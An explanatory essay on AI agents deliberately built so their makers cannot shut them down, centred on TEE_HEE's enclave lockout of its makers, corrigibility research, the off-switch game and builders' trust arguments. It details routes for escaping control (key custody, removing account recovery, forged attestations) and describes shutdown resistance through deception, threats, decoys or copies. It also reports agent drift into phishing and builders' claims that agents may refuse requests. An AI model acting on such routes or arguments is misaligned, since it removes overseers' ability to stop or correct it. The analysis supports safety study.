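# AI agents built without an off switch: the corrigibility objection and the replies to it

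## What corrigibility asks for, and how an agent is built to escape its maker's control

An unstoppable agent is an AI agent whose makers aim to design it so that no single person or organisation, including themselves, can halt it, though a given system may not achieve this. An early step was TEE_HEE, an automated account on the social network X that posted every half hour and could send and receive ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. According to the launch announcement, Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, a team from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, an Ethereum research group, built it so that followers could check that no human was writing the posts. Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), a software catalogue record, dates the code repository to 29 October 2024.

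### An agent with the only password

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a browser or a wallet, and receives the result as input to the next round. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) point out in *Trustless Autonomy* that most agents run on a central cloud server and send a paid request to a model company at every step. An off switch is any working means by which people can halt an agent. An ordinary agent has at least two, since its owner can end the process and the model company can ban the account. The owner usually also knows the agent's passwords, and can post under its name or spend its money without anyone outside noticing.

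TEE_HEE's makers wanted to give up that last power in a way that strangers could verify. Nobody can verify a promise to forget a password, so they used an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines the wider practice, confidential computing, as the protection of data in use, whereas older encryption protects data in storage or in transit. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the program works on readable data inside the enclave, cut off from other software, and that the processor encrypts the results again before they go out to main memory. TEE_HEE used Intel's TDX, which seals off a whole virtual machine.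 The team gave that machine no administrator login or remote access, so an administrator could do nothing to it except stop it.

The enclave also needed key custody, meaning sole possession of the passwords and cryptographic keys that control an account or wallet. This was easy for the wallet because whoever knows an Ethereum private key controls the funds, so the program generated a key inside the enclave and never sent it out. An X account is harder to secure because there are ways to get in without the password. X will send a reset link to an email address or phone, an old login may still be active on someone's laptop, and other apps may have permission to post. The makers also already knew the passwords to the accounts they started with.

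The program closed these routes. The makers gave it the login to an email account whose provider does not require a recovery option. It confirmed that the account had none and replaced the password with one it had generated itself. Then, using a browser inside the enclave, it logged in to X, changed that password too, linked the X account to the email account, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session. After that, a password reset led only to a mailbox that no person could open. To post each day, the program used an access token, a limited credential that X issues to software, which it also kept inside the enclave.

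### What outsiders could check

Without remote attestation, followers would have had only the makers' word for any of this. Remote attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that lets outsiders check which code an enclave is running. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes an attester that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that appraises the evidence, and a relying party that uses the appraisal to decide whether to trust the attester.

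TEE_HEE's attestation contained the name of the X account, a record of whether the machine's firmware was a known secure version, a chain of signatures leading back to Intel, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the virtual machine's image or start-up settings. The timing provided most of the proof, because the published code produced the attestation immediately after resetting the account's password, so a statement with that fingerprint and account name could exist only after the takeover. A sceptic could read the source code, rebuild the program, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the attestation.

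The enclave held the accounts, the agent's memory and the loop, but not the language model. It sent each request for text to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various models. Nous Research said openly that it was trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. OpenRouter could have changed TEE_HEE's posts, or ended them, without touching the enclave. An agent can avoid this dependence by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Hu and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips extend enclaves to the graphics processors that run such models.

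Attestation also doesn't show who has physical possession of the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats this as the gap that builders of such systems most often ignore. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract its signing keys and then forge attestations that passed the standard checks, on TDX among other systems. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice on one of these attacks, repeats that the company regards physical attacks of this type as out of scope. So if a maker keeps the machine, its attestation is rather weak evidence that the maker has no access. The evidence is stronger if the machine is in a guarded data centre owned by someone else, but the data centre's owner then controls the power supply.

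TEE_HEE's makers kept two means of control over it. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account's credentials to a log they could read, so they could recover the account or pass it to another AI system. (According to Nous Research, the wallet's key never left the enclave.) The whole agent also ran on one machine, which they could unplug at any time. TEE_HEE was therefore never an unstoppable agent by the definition above, although its makers gave up the power to correct it for the first week.

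### The four conditions

Research on corrigibility treats both of those powers as worth keeping. The technical use of the word goes back to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford. An AI system is corrigible, on their account, if it goes along with whatever its creators see as a correction, although a goal-directed system has reasons by default to resist. They set four conditions:

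1. The system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when these break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, and so creates only agents that are corrigible too.

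Besides obeying a stop command, a corrigible system must keep its own off switch working, and it must not evade this requirement by launching a copy without an off switch.

An agent's default reasons to resist shutdown follow from simple arithmetic. Soares and colleagues model an agent that maximises a score and has a shutdown button. The agent receives its task score if nobody presses the button and a fixed score *c* for shutting down if somebody does. As an illustration, suppose the task is worth 10 points and the chance of a press is one half. If the agent doesn't interfere, its expected score is 5 + 0.5*c*. Suppose it can also give up 1 point of its task score to distract the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. Its expected score is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so distracting them gives the higher expected score whenever *c* is below 7.75.

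Raising *c* instead gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed. If giving up the same 1 point can provoke the programmers into pressing it nine times out of ten, the agent expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*, and provoking them is worthwhile whenever *c* is above 10.25. The agent might then deliberately do harm to get itself shut down. The paper proves a general result. For any action that uses up points and makes a press less likely, some *c* is low enough to make the action worthwhile, and for any that makes a press more likely, some *c* is high enough.

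In this small model, the programmers can remove both temptations by setting *c* to 10, the best score the task offers, which leaves the agent indifferent to the button. But indifference does not satisfy the four conditions. Carey and Everitt point out in *Human Control* (2023) that an indifferent agent has no particular reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working, or to avoid creating agents that are not corrigible. They concluded that no algorithm up to then met all the conditions, except in some toy problems.

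*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves exact corrigibility for a single round of a formal off-switch game. For agents that act over many steps and create other agents, it bounds the probability of a violation, provided that the learned parts of the system are accurate enough and its planning is close to optimal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still uses the 2015 definition of corrigibility. It calls corrigibility clearly desirable for now, but says it may later have to be traded off against the wish to deploy agents autonomously.

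### Disposition and means

Those conditions mostly concern what an agent is disposed to do, whereas TEE_HEE's enclave limited what people could do to the agent. "Unstoppable" can refer to either.

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley compares two agents. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does not know that people can shut it down and has no way of preventing them, so it stops when people want it to, whatever it may want itself. Robot, an imaginary agent, knows about its off switch and can disable it, so whether it stops depends partly on its own goals. (Saying that an agent wants or knows something is shorthand here for saying that it acts as if it did.) For a shutdown button to be dependable, Thornley writes, the button must always work and stay within human control, and the agent must always shut down when somebody presses it.

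Corrigibility researchers worry that a capable agent will interfere with its makers' ability to shut it down. Builders of unstoppable agents remove the off switch themselves, and they can do this even to a program that has no tendency to resist. For example, a script that posted the time of day from inside TEE_HEE's enclave would have been as hard for its makers to tamper with as TEE_HEE was.

Conversely, an agent might have every reason to resist but no power to do so. Soares and colleagues think it is unwise to build such an agent, because a system smarter than its makers may find a way around limits they thought were solid. They would rather understand how to build a system that never has an incentive to resist.

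A corrigible agent running where nobody holds an off switch would presumably try to get the switch restored, or at least report that it was gone, and it would comply with any stop request that reached it. That has some value, but people would be relying entirely on the agent's good behaviour, with no other safeguard if its training had gone wrong.

The forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* followed a question from officials at the British Foreign Office, who had asked whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI system. It leaves aside the system's motives and lists six properties that make any system hard to unplug: it gains power quickly, it gains power unnoticed, it has redundant parts, people depend on it, it can defend itself, or it spreads. Several of these require no resistance from the system. Engineers routinely add redundancy because they consider it a serious design fault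 if one part's failure can bring down the whole, and people who depend on a system may themselves fight to keep it running. TEE_HEE had this fault, since it ran on one machine with one plug.

### Degrees of resistance

To describe how an agent can escape its maker's control, *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes autonomy from sovereignty. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent operates without continuous human direction, and sovereignty is the degree to which outside parties cannot unilaterally terminate it. An agent on a company's cloud account can work unattended for weeks, but the company can still delete it with one command. A rigid set of rules on a blockchain decides very little, yet it may keep running even if its author wants to stop it. Hu and Rong use "sovereignty" only for this practical condition, not to claim that the agent has legitimate authority or rights.

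Builders often prefer the label "self-sovereign agent", which they use loosely, usually to mean an agent that holds its own keys and pays for its own operation. Someone else may still be able to shut such an agent down. Hu and colleagues' stricter 2025 definition of sovereignty also requires that no higher power can override the agent's decisions.

According to Hu and Rong, an agent gets its sovereignty from what it runs on, which they divide into six layers. The last column below shows where TEE_HEE fits in their scheme, based on details Nous Research published.

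| Layer | What it consists of | How it resists override | TEE_HEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Cables, data centres, wireless links | Redundant routes keep the global network up when one part fails | One machine, which the makers could unplug |
| Internet protocols | The rules that route data | Traffic can take another path | No special protection |
| Blockchain | A shared ledger, and programs on it, that thousands of independent computers run | Changing or halting a program takes the agreement of a large majority, unless its author built in a control | Held the wallet's funds, but did not run the agent |
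| Decentralised hardware networks | Markets that pay independent owners for the use of their processors | No one owner supplies all the computing power | Not used |
| Enclave | Sealed areas of a processor | The machine's owner cannot read or alter the program | Intel TDX |
| Agent | The model, its memory and its keys | Nobody else holds the keys | Keys and memory inside the enclave, model outside it |

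The scheme has no layer for companies such as X, which could have suspended TEE_HEE's account even if the enclave kept the password secure. Hu and Rong recognize this problem when they discuss an earlier agent on X, counting the platform as a single point of failure.

They call the resistance of these layers "infrastructural hardness" and place it on a spectrum. The soft end is a centralised service whose operator a court can order to switch it off. At the hard end, no single party can intervene, not even the original developers. An agent moves towards the hard end as its program runs on more machines in more places, as it gains sole control of its keys, and as changes to its rules require wider agreement. Money also makes an agent harder to stop, since an agent with funds can survive the loss of a provider. Code that nobody can modify after deployment has the same effect, as does, less obviously,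 a history of earlier choices that limits what anyone can now change.

Hu and Rong offer no way to measure hardness and leave open how the layers add up. They write that these properties combine across layers, but also that an agent remains vulnerable to a failure at any one of them. The second remark probably deserves more weight, because if an agent needs every layer to run, somebody can stop it by disabling the softest one. TEE_HEE had a sealed enclave and a wallet on a global blockchain, but unplugging the machine would have stopped it. Spreading an agent over ten machines with ten owners removes that weakness, but if all ten use the same model supplier, the agent still stops when the supplier cuts it off.

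No single party can stop the agents that are hardest to shut down, but Hu and Rong allow that several parties might do it together, such as the operators of a blockchain. They leave open how to organise such action and who would have the standing to ask for it.

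## The objection: removing the off switch reverses the aim of corrigibility research

The objection to unstoppable agents does not assume that they are hostile. It starts from what nobody knows about them:

1. Nobody can yet verify an AI agent's goals, so some agents will prove to have goals that their makers did not intend.
2. When an agent's goals prove wrong, the remedy is to stop it, and then to correct it or leave it off.
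3. An unstoppable design removes that remedy by choice and for good.

If all three premises hold, anyone who releases such an agent accepts, on behalf of everyone it affects, whatever it turns out to do. Some critics add that releasing weak agents of this kind will make it normal to release strong ones, but this is a prediction about developers and needs separate evidence.

The objection is to agents that nobody can shut down, not to autonomy itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* borrows an example from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in which a self-driving car does all the driving but the passenger chooses the destination and can tell it to stop at any moment. An agent could likewise run unsupervised for months without raising the objection, provided that somebody could end the run. The third premise also does not fully apply to every agent in an enclave. TEE_HEE's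 makers locked themselves out of its accounts for seven days but could unplug it throughout.

### Who makes the objection

Corrigibility researchers have written almost nothing about agents that people deliberately build without an off switch. They assume that the designer wants the switch to work, and study how to keep the agent from interfering with it. Thornley comes closest in a footnote, where he warns that if researchers can offer only agents that shut down reliably but are not much use, developers may choose useful agents that don't shut down reliably. Those developers would be giving up reliable shutdown to get usefulness, whereas the builders of unstoppable agents specifically want there to be no off switch. The objection therefore comes mostly from other people, who apply the researchers' reasoning to this case.

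The best-known form of this objection is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The paper ranks AI systems on a five-step scale. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses between paths, then picks which tools to use, then decides whether to keep going. At the top, which the paper calls "fully autonomous", the model writes and runs its own new code, beyond limits set in advance. The researchers examined how 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, fare as people hand over more control. Several benefits grew along the scale, such as how much an agent can help, but so did the risks to safety, security and privacy.

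That definition of full autonomy differs from the definition of an unstoppable agent. A coding assistant that writes and runs its own programs may count as fully autonomous even though its owner can close the laptop. A script that only posts the time of day from a sealed enclave is near the bottom of the autonomy scale, yet its maker may have no way to correct it. Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent free to write code might find a way to override human control, whereas the builder of an unstoppable agent has already removed that control.

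Their recommendations apply more directly. They call for reliable override systems and for people to have access to the environment where an agent runs, so that they can say no to the agent. An enclave is designed to deny people that access. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This supports having a person check before an irreversible step more than it supports off switches, because a switch helps only if someone can reach it before the harm is done.

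Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit in full autonomy. They considered the arguments that fully autonomous agents would help people understand human intelligence or offset human error. They also considered the argument that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous anyway, and replied that people should keep some control over that too. They did not consider the reason that builders of unstoppable agents usually give, which is that strangers can trust an agent if its maker cannot tamper with it. So their finding doesn't settle whether unstoppable agents have a clear benefit.

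Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also raised the objection in February 2026, after a developer who goes by Sigil announced on X an AI agent that could fund itself, improve itself and replicate with no human involved. Buterin replied that this was wrong. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI systems. He thought the result for now was a lot of worthless content, but that once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, the same distance raises the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* quotes him as adding that the point of Ethereum "is to set us free".

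Buterin does not object to unstoppable software in general. On the same day, he promoted a change to Ethereum that would make it harder for anyone to keep a transaction off the network. He evidently wants people to have infrastructure that nobody can block, but does not want AI agents to run on it without people. However, the change would presumably protect an agent's transactions as well as a person's.

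COAI Research's *Position* discusses the same agent, Automaton, as a case of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence by degrees rather than in a single takeover. Automaton's developers say that it stops existing if it cannot cover its costs. Buterin and COAI Research are therefore objecting to agents that no longer need people, which is a broader concern than a missing off switch.

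Two academic papers strengthen the first premise by arguing that an agent can go wrong even if its goal was harmless at launch. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that is tasked with bringing in steady revenue and adjusts its methods to whatever pays. If spam or phishing pays better than honest work, the agent may drift into it without anyone planning it. Qu and colleagues expect alignment training, which tries to instil legal and ethical limits, to make such drift less likely but not to rule it out. They define these agents partly by their resistance to shutdown by any single party, so the drift would occur in a system that is already hard to stop. Their evidence is indirect. People have used language models for spam and phishing, but that doesn't show that an agent has ever drifted into either by itself.

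Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, ask what happens when an agent's owner dies or loses the keys. They compare the owner's instructions to a contract, which can't cover every contingency. Normally the owner fills the gaps by watching the agent and correcting it. Without an owner, nobody notices or corrects drift in the agent's behaviour, so the drift accumulates. They point to Spore.fun, an experiment begun in 2024 in which language-model agents hold their own wallets and create successors. After exposure to social media, its agents came to express diverging ideologies. Much of the paper is fiction about an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, and it doesn't estimate how often any of this would happen. Hu, who also co-wrote *Trustless Autonomy* and *Sovereign Agents*, is one of the people who have studied these agents most closely, and shares the critics' worry about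 them.

### Why shutdown is hard even for designers who want it

A builder might answer that an agent doesn't need an off switch if its goals are right from the start. Thornley agrees that an agent that always did what people wanted would also stop whenever they wanted. But no simple formula captures people's complicated preferences, and developers produce today's most capable systems by automated trial and error, which leaves them with little idea of what goes on inside. He therefore looks for agents that shut down on request even if their goals are wrong, and proves three theorems about why such agents are hard to design.

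The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. Thornley's assumptions are mild. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a better chance of an outcome it likes.

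His next theorem shows that an agent can only rarely be indifferent to the button, which would have been the obvious solution. Imagine an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run can be short, because somebody shuts it down early, or long, and in either case it may find between zero and five facts. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four. It can't also be indifferent between that short run and a long run with five, because it would then have to value four facts and five equally in long runs. So each short run can tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most 6 are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one run to the other, so it cares whether somebody presses the button.

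The last theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to interfere with the button. Patience here means willingness to give something up now for more later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which takes only a little patience. If the button is due to be pressed before tomorrow's work, the agent will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the press and discover the 101. A sufficiently impatient agent might not find interference worth the sacrifice, but it would not be very useful either.

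Developers could instead train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that they could tell whether this had worked. They might punish it for physically blocking the button, but it could also hide what it was doing, argue people out of pressing the button, make threats, build a decoy, or create copies of itself that ignore the real button. Even if they trained against all these tricks, the agent might have learned to avoid only those tricks rather than interference in general, and nobody can currently inspect the agent to find out which it learned. The aversion might also be too weak, lasting throughout training but failing when the agent encounters a much bigger opportunity than any it had in training.

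The theorems apply only to agents that satisfy their conditions, so they do not prove that a real language model will resist being shut down. Thornley means them as a guide to which conditions a safe agent would have to break. He was exploring agents that break completeness, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent with gaps in its preferences might have no preference between long and short runs and still care about the number of facts. The theorems do show that competence alone does not make an agent willing to stop.

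Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes a different route in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He first proves that no single reward score can produce corrigible behaviour in every environment of a certain type, in which the agent can shut down, can tamper with its own reward, and can collect reward from states that people regard as catastrophic. His design therefore gives the agent five separate scores and ranks them:

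1. Deference: the agent gains by waiting for a person's approval, and loses by acting without it or by switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses if it changes the chance that a person's stop command will work.
3. Truthfulness: it loses if anything it tells people is false.
4. Caution: it loses by closing off options that would otherwise have stayed open.
5. The task it was built for.

Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that the largest possible reward for the task cannot make up for acting without permission. Such an agent keeps its off switch accessible even if that means failing at the task.

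The proof assumes an agent that has these scores, and training a model to have them accurately is a further problem. Nayebi also considers an agent that an attacker has modified. No general procedure can decide whether such an agent will ever violate corrigibility, though checks over a fixed, limited number of steps are feasible. That limit is a drawback for an agent meant to run indefinitely, since the check would cover only the beginning of its operation.

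As recently as September 2026, the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* described corrigibility as hard to guarantee in theory, so the first premise looks sound. Designers who put the off switch above everything else cannot yet be sure that a capable agent will respect it, and builders who make no such attempt know no more about their agents' goals.

### What an off switch is worth

The second premise, that stopping an agent is the remedy, needs more care because the people who hold the switch also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) offer a way to reason about this in *The Off-Switch Game*. They call the ability to turn a system off "one of the primary tools" against misbehaving AI and ask when an agent would want people to keep that ability.

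Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is uncertain what that is. It can take an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either lets it proceed, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0.

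If the human knows the sign of *U* and chooses sensibly, waiting is never the worse option. The robot proceeds when the action is good and is off when the action is bad. Its incentive to keep the switch is the average value of waiting minus the average value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a fully rational human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because information never hurts a decision-maker who gives up nothing to use it. A switch that went off at random would carry no information, so the robot would have no reason to preserve it.

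The result is weaker if the human makes mistakes. The original paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. A robot that is certain of what the human wants will defer only to a human who never makes a mistake. In a later version of the game, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that if the human's rationality is limited, a robot that keeps its switch must be uncertain about what the human wants. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking for permission and gets little done.

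The game is framed from the robot's point of view, but a designer deciding whether to build in a switch can do much the same calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent is about to take an action worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05.

Without a switch, the action is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. With a switch whose holder always stops the bad case and never the good one, it is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The switch adds 5, the average loss it prevents.

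Now let the holder also stop good actions by mistake, or for bad motives, with probability *q*. The average falls to 9.5 × (1 − *q*), which is still better than 4.5 as long as *q* is below about 0.53. The holder can wrongly block half of all good actions and the switch is still worth having. The answer depends heavily on the worst case:

| Worst case | Average without a switch | Average with a perfect holder | Switch worth keeping while *q* is below |
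|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 0.11 |
| −100 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.53 |
| −1,000 | −40.5 | 9.5 | 1 (without a switch, the agent should not run) |

In the bottom row, running the agent without a switch is worse than not running it, which is worth 0. Giving the switch to anyone who lets some good actions through is better than not running the agent. With these probabilities, the agent isn't worth running without a switch if the worst case is below −190.

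A fixed *q* is a crude assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. This person lets an action through with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β at 10, they wrongly stop the +10 action about 27 per cent of the time and almost never let the −100 action through. According to the table, giving this person the off switch is well worth it when the worst case is −100, but does more harm than good when the worst case is −20.

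Holders also miss bad cases. If the holder misses half of them, the break-even *q* for a worst case of −100 drops from 0.53 to 0.26. If the worst case is −1,000 and the holder misses more than 19 per cent of the bad cases, the agent is not worth running, with or without the switch. A switch therefore does not justify releasing a dangerous agent, and it adds little if the holder cannot see what the agent is doing.

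So far the holder has had to judge each action in advance, but real holders mostly react after something has gone wrong, and this is where the permanence of an unstoppable design matters most. Suppose the doubt is instead about the agent's goal. With probability 0.95 the goal is right and the agent gains 10 in every round, and with probability 0.05 it is wrong and the agent loses 100 in every round. Over 20 rounds without a switch, the average total is 190 − 100 = 90. A holder with no foresight who switches the agent off after the first loss raises it to 190 − 5 = 185, and the gap widens with every further round. Wrongly stopping an agent can also usually be undone by restarting it, whereas wrongly making one unstoppable is permanent.

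In these sums, a builder who removes the switch is in effect assuming that *q* is high, because holders will censor, steal or give in to pressure, and that the worst case is mild. The critics assume that the worst case is severe, or will become so as agents grow more capable. Both can be right about different agents. If an agent only posts jokes and holds a few dollars, a corrupt switch-holder may well be a greater danger than the agent itself.

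### Whether "reverses" is the right word

One can reasonably argue that removing the off switch does not reverse the aim of corrigibility research. Soares and colleagues define corrigibility by how a system behaves. An enclave does not change a model's training, so a model that would have complied with a stop request outside the enclave would also comply inside it. TEE_HEE's language model ran outside the enclave, and nothing its makers did to the passwords could have made it less likely to comply.

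A builder could go further and argue that removing the switch solves the problem Thornley describes, because an agent with no shutdown button has no reason to deceive the person who would press it. But that deception was a problem because it threatened people's ability to stop the agent, and removing the switch takes away that ability itself. An agent that pursues goals also still has the usual reasons to mislead any platform that can suspend its account or supplier that can cut off its model.

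The better reply to the builders comes from the definition of corrigibility. Two of its four conditions, on repairing safety measures and on preserving the programmers' control, concern the means of correction, not obedience. TEE_HEE's program did the opposite on its first day by locking its makers out of its accounts. Corrigibility researchers would have treated this as a textbook failure if an agent had done it on its own initiative, but here people wrote the script and ran it on purpose.

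That last difference matters somewhat, because the conditions constrain the system and place no duty on the people who build it. Nayebi's design penalises an agent for changing people's access to the switch, compared with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. If nobody could have reached the switch in the first place, there is no change to penalise, so an agent could score perfectly on preserving the switch where no switch exists. Such an agent would be of little use to its builder, however, because its highest-ranked value is to wait for a person's approval, and with nobody there to give it, the agent would presumably keep waiting.

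Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so a corrigible agent can do net harm and an agent that ignores its off switch can do good. His guarantee that his own design is beneficial requires a vigilant overseer who turns the agent off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping. Builders of an unstoppable agent can fairly say that it might be beneficial, but they cannot rely on his guarantee, because they have removed the overseer.

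Builders of unstoppable agents do reverse the aim of corrigibility research. Corrigibility researchers want people to be able to correct an AI system after switching it on, and these builders work to make sure that people can't. But "reverse" is misleading if it suggests that the builders are training agents to resist. On Thornley's account, a dependable shutdown needs both a working button and an agent that responds to it. Researchers have worked on getting the agent to respond and on keeping it from tampering with the button, and have assumed that its makers would supply one. The builders leave out the button, and the problems researchers have been working on remain unsolved.

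A maker who is locked out of an agent's enclave can neither shut the agent down nor fix its bugs. If the agent has good goals but contains an error, losing the ability to repair it may be worse than losing the ability to shut it down.

None of the definitions settles who should hold the switch. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. It lists building an agent that accepts legitimate control and refuses illegitimate control as an unsolved problem. Builders of unstoppable agents answer that no single holder, themselves included, deserves the trust that a switch requires.

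## The builders' case: strangers can trust an agent that nobody can tamper with

Builders argue that people who don't know an agent's maker have no good reason to trust the agent until the maker can prove they have given up the power to interfere with it. Otherwise, someone who sends the agent money, or buys a token because of its posts, has to consider how the maker might use that power.

### Why a promise is not enough

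When Nous Research announced TEE_HEE, it argued that followers can't tell whether a developer is leaving an agent alone, because nobody can verify the developer's promise to forget a password. The announcement calls an agent that can't prove its independence "a very sophisticated puppet". The puppeteer may sincerely intend to let the puppet move by itself, but as long as it has strings, the audience can't know whether anyone is pulling them.

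The team's example was Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the artist Andy Ayrey that had been posting on X since June 2024. Nous Research accepted that Truth Terminal's operators might be passing on the model's words faithfully, but people still handled the posts or the passwords, so readers could not check. A lot of money depended on those posts. According to Hu and Rong, Truth Terminal obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and a token launched by its supporters reached a peak valuation of $1 billion.

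Some developers have abused this power. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or approve salary payments. They also compared seven platforms that advertise autonomous agents. On four, the operator controls what the agent does, and none makes its agents fully independent of whoever runs the machine.

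Reputation and the courts deal with cheating by banks and auction houses, but they may not be enough when software agents rely on a trusted go-between, according to Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. Most of the group worked at Flashbots or the Ethereum Foundation. One of their examples is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60. An auctioneer who sees the bids first can add a fake one of $99, and the winner then pays $99 and sees nothing wrong.

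A go-between can also take bribes to misreport one agent's actions to another, at little risk if no single participant can prove the cheating. Punishing cheats afterwards works badly when cheating once earns more than the penalty costs, and Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss from such a mismatch. They favour commitments that cryptography enforces, though they admit that hardly anyone had tested these on cooperating AI systems. Blockchains don't get rid of go-betweens altogether either, because whoever puts the transactions in order sees them early and can trade ahead of them.

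In game theory, a maker who destroys their own access to an agent is making a commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) suggests that the most common way for one party to commit unconditionally is to do something that is hard to reverse. The builders apply this logic to the off switch, arguing that if no one has it, there is nobody to bribe or threaten. Even an honest holder can be hacked or threatened, and a dishonest one can sell the switch to the highest bidder.

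Some builders also want independence for the agent's own sake. Nous Research's announcement describes AI systems as subjects with a right to refuse requests, and Cyan and Ruderman's *ERC-8181* (2025), a proposed Ethereum standard for agents that own themselves, calls such systems potential persons rather than property. Its first author, Kieran Cyan, is an AI agent. If an agent has interests of its own, stopping it might wrong it even if every stranger trusted the holder of the switch. The case from trust doesn't depend on this argument, and most of the evidence about builders' motives concerns trust.

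### What builders told interviewers

The main evidence is *Trustless Autonomy*, an interview study by Hu and colleagues. They interviewed 13 people with experience deploying these agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most were developers or founders, whose companies included firms that rent out decentralised computing, a game studio, a social app and an investment firm. Two were researchers. The team also transcribed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum where the speakers included Vitalik Buterin. One team member sorted the material into themes and the others reviewed the work.

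The main motive the study found was trust, for several reasons. One developer thought that AI systems don't trick people the way humans do. Another said that in decentralised finance people trust an agent because no human holds its keys, "so it won't be dumped". To dump a token is to sell a large holding all at once, which typically makes other owners' tokens nearly worthless. A third asked how depositors could know that nobody would hijack the agent or build a secret way in, and saw an enclave as the only solution. Others distrusted any system that one company can edit. The study also lists privacy, community ownership and resistance to censorship as motives.

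Some reasons were more practical. The creator of the social app pointed out that people come and go, while an agent can keep carrying out a policy without anyone waking at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. The same interviewee liked that an agent's votes and payments are on a public ledger, where anyone can compare them with what the agent was supposed to do. Hu and colleagues conclude that builders hope to reduce collusion and bribery among insiders by putting budget rules into code.

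The study is good evidence of what builders say they want, but weaker evidence about users. Hu and colleagues found participants by emailing known developers and asking them for further names, a method they acknowledge favours people with similar backgrounds. Builders may well be right that users fear theft, censorship and insider dealing more than a mistake by the machine, but the study cannot confirm this because ordinary users were not in the sample. One interviewee, a manager at a finance company, described users who treat the money they put into an agent as game tokens and don't much care if they lose it. Such users presumably need little proof that nobody can tamper with the agent.

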